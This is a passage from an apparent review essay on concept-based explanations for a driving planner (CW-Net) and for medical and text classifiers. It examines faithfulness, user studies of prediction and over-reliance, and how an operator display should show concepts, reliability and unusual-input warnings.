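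CW-Net can choose because $C$ also receives the trajectory and gives each candidate its own values. Imagine a scoring layer that multiplies "approaching stopped vehicle" by 2 and subtracts "close to another vehicle":

| Candidate | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | "Close to another vehicle" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.09 |
| Continue | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The car brakes, and the dashboard shows 72% and 35%. But the choice depended on the difference between 0.72 and 0.60, which the driver doesn't see. The stopped vehicle alone can't explain that difference, because it is there in both cases. Part of the difference can be legitimate, since a trajectory that turns into a side street isn't "approaching" the vehicle. But the training also rewards any other difference that helps to copy the planner's choice, so the value may partly mean "this trajectory brakes".

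Kenny and colleagues report that high values of "approaching stopped vehicle" coincided with braking in all their tests. We would expect this whether or not the name is accurate. A better test would be to check whether the value still predicts braking in scenes that people have labelled as having no stopped vehicle. If it does, the name is at least partly wrong, although the value could still be a useful warning that the car is about to brake.

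The claim of causal faithfulness also doesn't cover everything the car did. The test with the parked cars used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier runs in parallel with the planner's scoring, so the concept values didn't determine the decision. In the cyclist test, by Tomov's account, the rule-based systems overruled the planner, which contradicts his statement that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it.

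### Changing a belief and foreseeing a failure

To test whether the explanations help other people, Kenny and colleagues ran an online study with 120 participants, who followed the key events from the three situations. One group received CW-Net's explanations, and the other received generic ones of similar complexity. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken guess. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones (standard deviations 1.63 and 0.89).

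This is a very large effect. Cohen's $d$, the difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings, is 1.58. If the ratings were normally distributed, there would be about an 87% chance that a random person from the first group agreed with the mistaken guess less than a random person from the second group did.

However, the study measures whether people gave up a wrong belief, which is not enough for an operator. Someone who no longer thinks the cone stopped the car may still be unable to predict what the car will do at the next junction. The explanation also hints at the answer. A person who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" and is then asked about a cone will probably doubt the cone, even if the explanation is wrong. In a fourth scenario, which the researchers dropped, the explanation shifted people's ratings even though the car had braked for another reason. People's belief in the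 explanation is therefore not evidence that they understand the car.

MIT News reports that in larger online studies for the published paper, which used real driving situations from Las Vegas, the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour. Prediction is a much better measure, but it is still unclear how well people predicted the errors in particular. If a planner makes an error in 2% of situations, someone who always predicts normal driving will be right 98% of the time and miss every error.

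### Experiments on predicting a model

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) introduced a stricter test, which the CRAFT paper later used for concepts. Participants see five pictures with the model's predictions and, in some groups, an explanation of each. They then predict the model's output on seven new pictures, and repeat the procedure twice. The new pictures come without explanations, because an explanation can give away the prediction without teaching anything about the model. Participants never see the true labels, and each sees at most one kind of explanation.

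The researchers tested heat maps this way with 1,150 online workers. The best heat map raised the workers' accuracy in the final round from 62.9% to 84.1% for a model that tells huskies from wolves by the background. No heat map helped significantly for a model that often confuses two kinds of fox. Half of the fox pictures were ones the model got wrong, so this task comes closest to an operator's job.

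A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture, regardless of the model. It did slightly worse than people without explanations on the husky and fox tasks (0.95 and 0.94 times the baseline), but not on a third task with leaves (1.02). Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The differences are small for groups of about 30 people, but the result at least shows that giving people more to look at doesn't automatically help them.

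They also found that the usual measure of a heat map's faithfulness didn't predict how useful it was to people. Heat maps were least useful where the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes, as the ears of two foxes do. This fits Fel's hypothesis that heat maps don't show what the model detects in a region. Concepts should show this, but results have been mixed, with CRAFT helping on the huskies but not on the foxes. Colin and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped people find the features that biased a model.

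Results for text look better. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) introduced ECO-Concept, a method whose explanations let participants predict a model's output with 98.3% accuracy on beer reviews and 86.7% on news articles, compared with 83.3% and 78.3% for ConceptSHAP. But participants saw an explanation of the same text whose output they were predicting. If the model's concepts for a beer review include one such as "pleasant aroma", it's easy to guess that the model rated the aroma highly. In a car, such an explanation arrives together with the decision, so it helps the driver foresee an error only if the explanation changes before the car's motion does, or if she learns a rule from it that works next time.

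Studies like these are expensive, so *ConSim* (2025) replaces the participants with language models. The language model receives a description of the task and the concepts, studies examples with the model's predictions, and then predicts the outputs for new examples. This makes it easier to compare many explanation methods. However, a language model can often work out the likely answer from the text alone. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which replicates and extends ConSim, warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations. A high score is then only weak evidence that the explanations are good, and no evidence that a tired driver would understand them. The method is useful for discarding bad explanations before a study with people, but it can't replace that study.

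### Relying on the model too much

An operator over-relies on a model when she accepts output she should have rejected. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates reliance from trust, the willingness to give a system the benefit of the doubt. Too much trust can cause over-reliance, but so can a mistake or the wish to avoid responsibility for a decision. A questionnaire about trust therefore doesn't show how people will behave when the model is wrong.

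In a study of emails and sparrows by Bogani and colleagues, people who saw only the model's label did about as well as someone who always accepted it, which would have given a score of 80%. Seeing the concepts helped people reject wrong labels for emails, but 32% of their answers to the misclassified emails still repeated the model's mistake. Some of these people would have made the same mistake without any help, so this figure is an upper limit on over-reliance.

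Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who had corrected concepts gave lower ratings than the label-only group to the statement that the system could do better than a novice human (medians of 3.5 against 4 for emails, and 4 against 5 for sparrows). Bogani and colleagues treat this mainly as a drawback, but it could equally be an advantage, since these people had seen the model get concepts wrong. People should trust the model less in the cases where it is wrong, and an average rating doesn't measure whether they do.

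There is much less evidence from clinicians. In the dermatology study by Furby and colleagues, described earlier, correcting concepts did not generally make the model's diagnoses more accurate. Bogani and colleagues point out that the study had no comparison groups in which doctors worked without support, saw only the label, or saw concepts they couldn't change. We therefore can't tell whether the concepts improved the doctors' performance, worsened it or made no difference. To measure over-reliance, a study would also have to include enough cases where the model is confidently wrong, and compare the doctors' diagnoses before and after they see its output.

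Studies of other explanations suggest that doctors' preferences are also an unreliable guide. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), participants often justified a diagnosis by ruling out others, but experts gave low scores to system-generated explanations that did the same. Participants suggested adapting explanations to the difficulty of the case and giving less experienced doctors more detail. This is plausible but needs testing, because these doctors may also be the least able to notice a wrong concept.

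A correct diagnosis can also come with wrong reasons. *ReCAP* (2026) studied models that obtain one concept at a time until they are confident of a diagnosis. With the strongest earlier method, an average of 27.07% of correct diagnoses across five data sets relied on at least one wrongly predicted concept. ReCAP's method, which allows for the classifier's possible errors when choosing concepts, reduced the share to 9.6%. A doctor who notices a wrong concept may reject a correct diagnosis, while one who misses it may record a symptom that the patient doesn't have.

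### What the display should show

The display should show few concepts, because long lists are tiring to read and more likely to contain an error. If each concept value is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, all the values are right 86% of the time with 5 concepts but only 40% of the time with 30. ReCAP's approach of stopping once the evidence is sufficient suits a doctor who has time to follow it. A fixed set of concepts in fixed places is probably better for a driver, who can't search a changing list at speed.

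The choice of concepts should depend on what the operator can do about them. A driver can slow down near cyclists, so "close to cyclist" is worth showing even if it rarely affects the planner. It would also help to show the concept that most distinguished the planner's chosen trajectory from the runner-up. In the example above, "close to another vehicle" was 0.35 for both candidates, so it could be left out.

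Each concept also needs some indication of how reliable it is. A reading of 72% is a probability only if the concept is present in about 72% of the cases with that reading. CW-Net's early version, with an average precision of 23%, was far from meeting this condition. The developer can correct the percentages using held-out data, and should also state how often the classifier misses the concept. Otherwise, a driver who sees "Cyclist: 1%" can't tell whether there is no cyclist or the classifier has missed one. If a concept is as unreliable as the F1 score of 0.00 implied for cyclists, it is better to replace the percentage with a warning such as "This display can't detect cyclists."

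The display should also warn the operator about unusual inputs, because a concept classifier produces values even for situations it was not trained on. If the values have to add up to 100%, a fallen tree on the road has to count as some mixture of vehicles and cyclists. The obvious method is to measure how far the activations lie from those in the training data and give a warning above a threshold. The threshold has to be high enough that ordinary scenes almost never exceed it. If the planner runs ten times a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a threshold exceeded by 1% of ordinary scenes could produce 360 false alarms an hour, which drivers would soon ignore.

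Such a warning would probably have missed the cyclist, though. The planner had no suitable input features for cyclists, so its activations may have looked like those for an ordinary road. Since the perception system had detected the cyclist, a more promising warning would alert the driver whenever the perception system detects a cyclist and the planner's concept value stays near zero. The driver should be careful whether the planner or the concept classifier is at fault.

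In the cyclist test, a simple light that came on when the safety rules overrode the planner would have shown the driver after the first run, without any concepts, that the planner hadn't stopped the car. Any study of a concept display should include a group that gets this kind of plain status information, to test whether the concepts add anything.

The study should pause a recording shortly before the car acts and ask participants whether they would take over. The recordings should include failures that the designers did not use when developing the display. The researchers should count unnecessary takeovers as well as missed failures. If they counted only missed failures, a display that just makes people nervous would look like a success.
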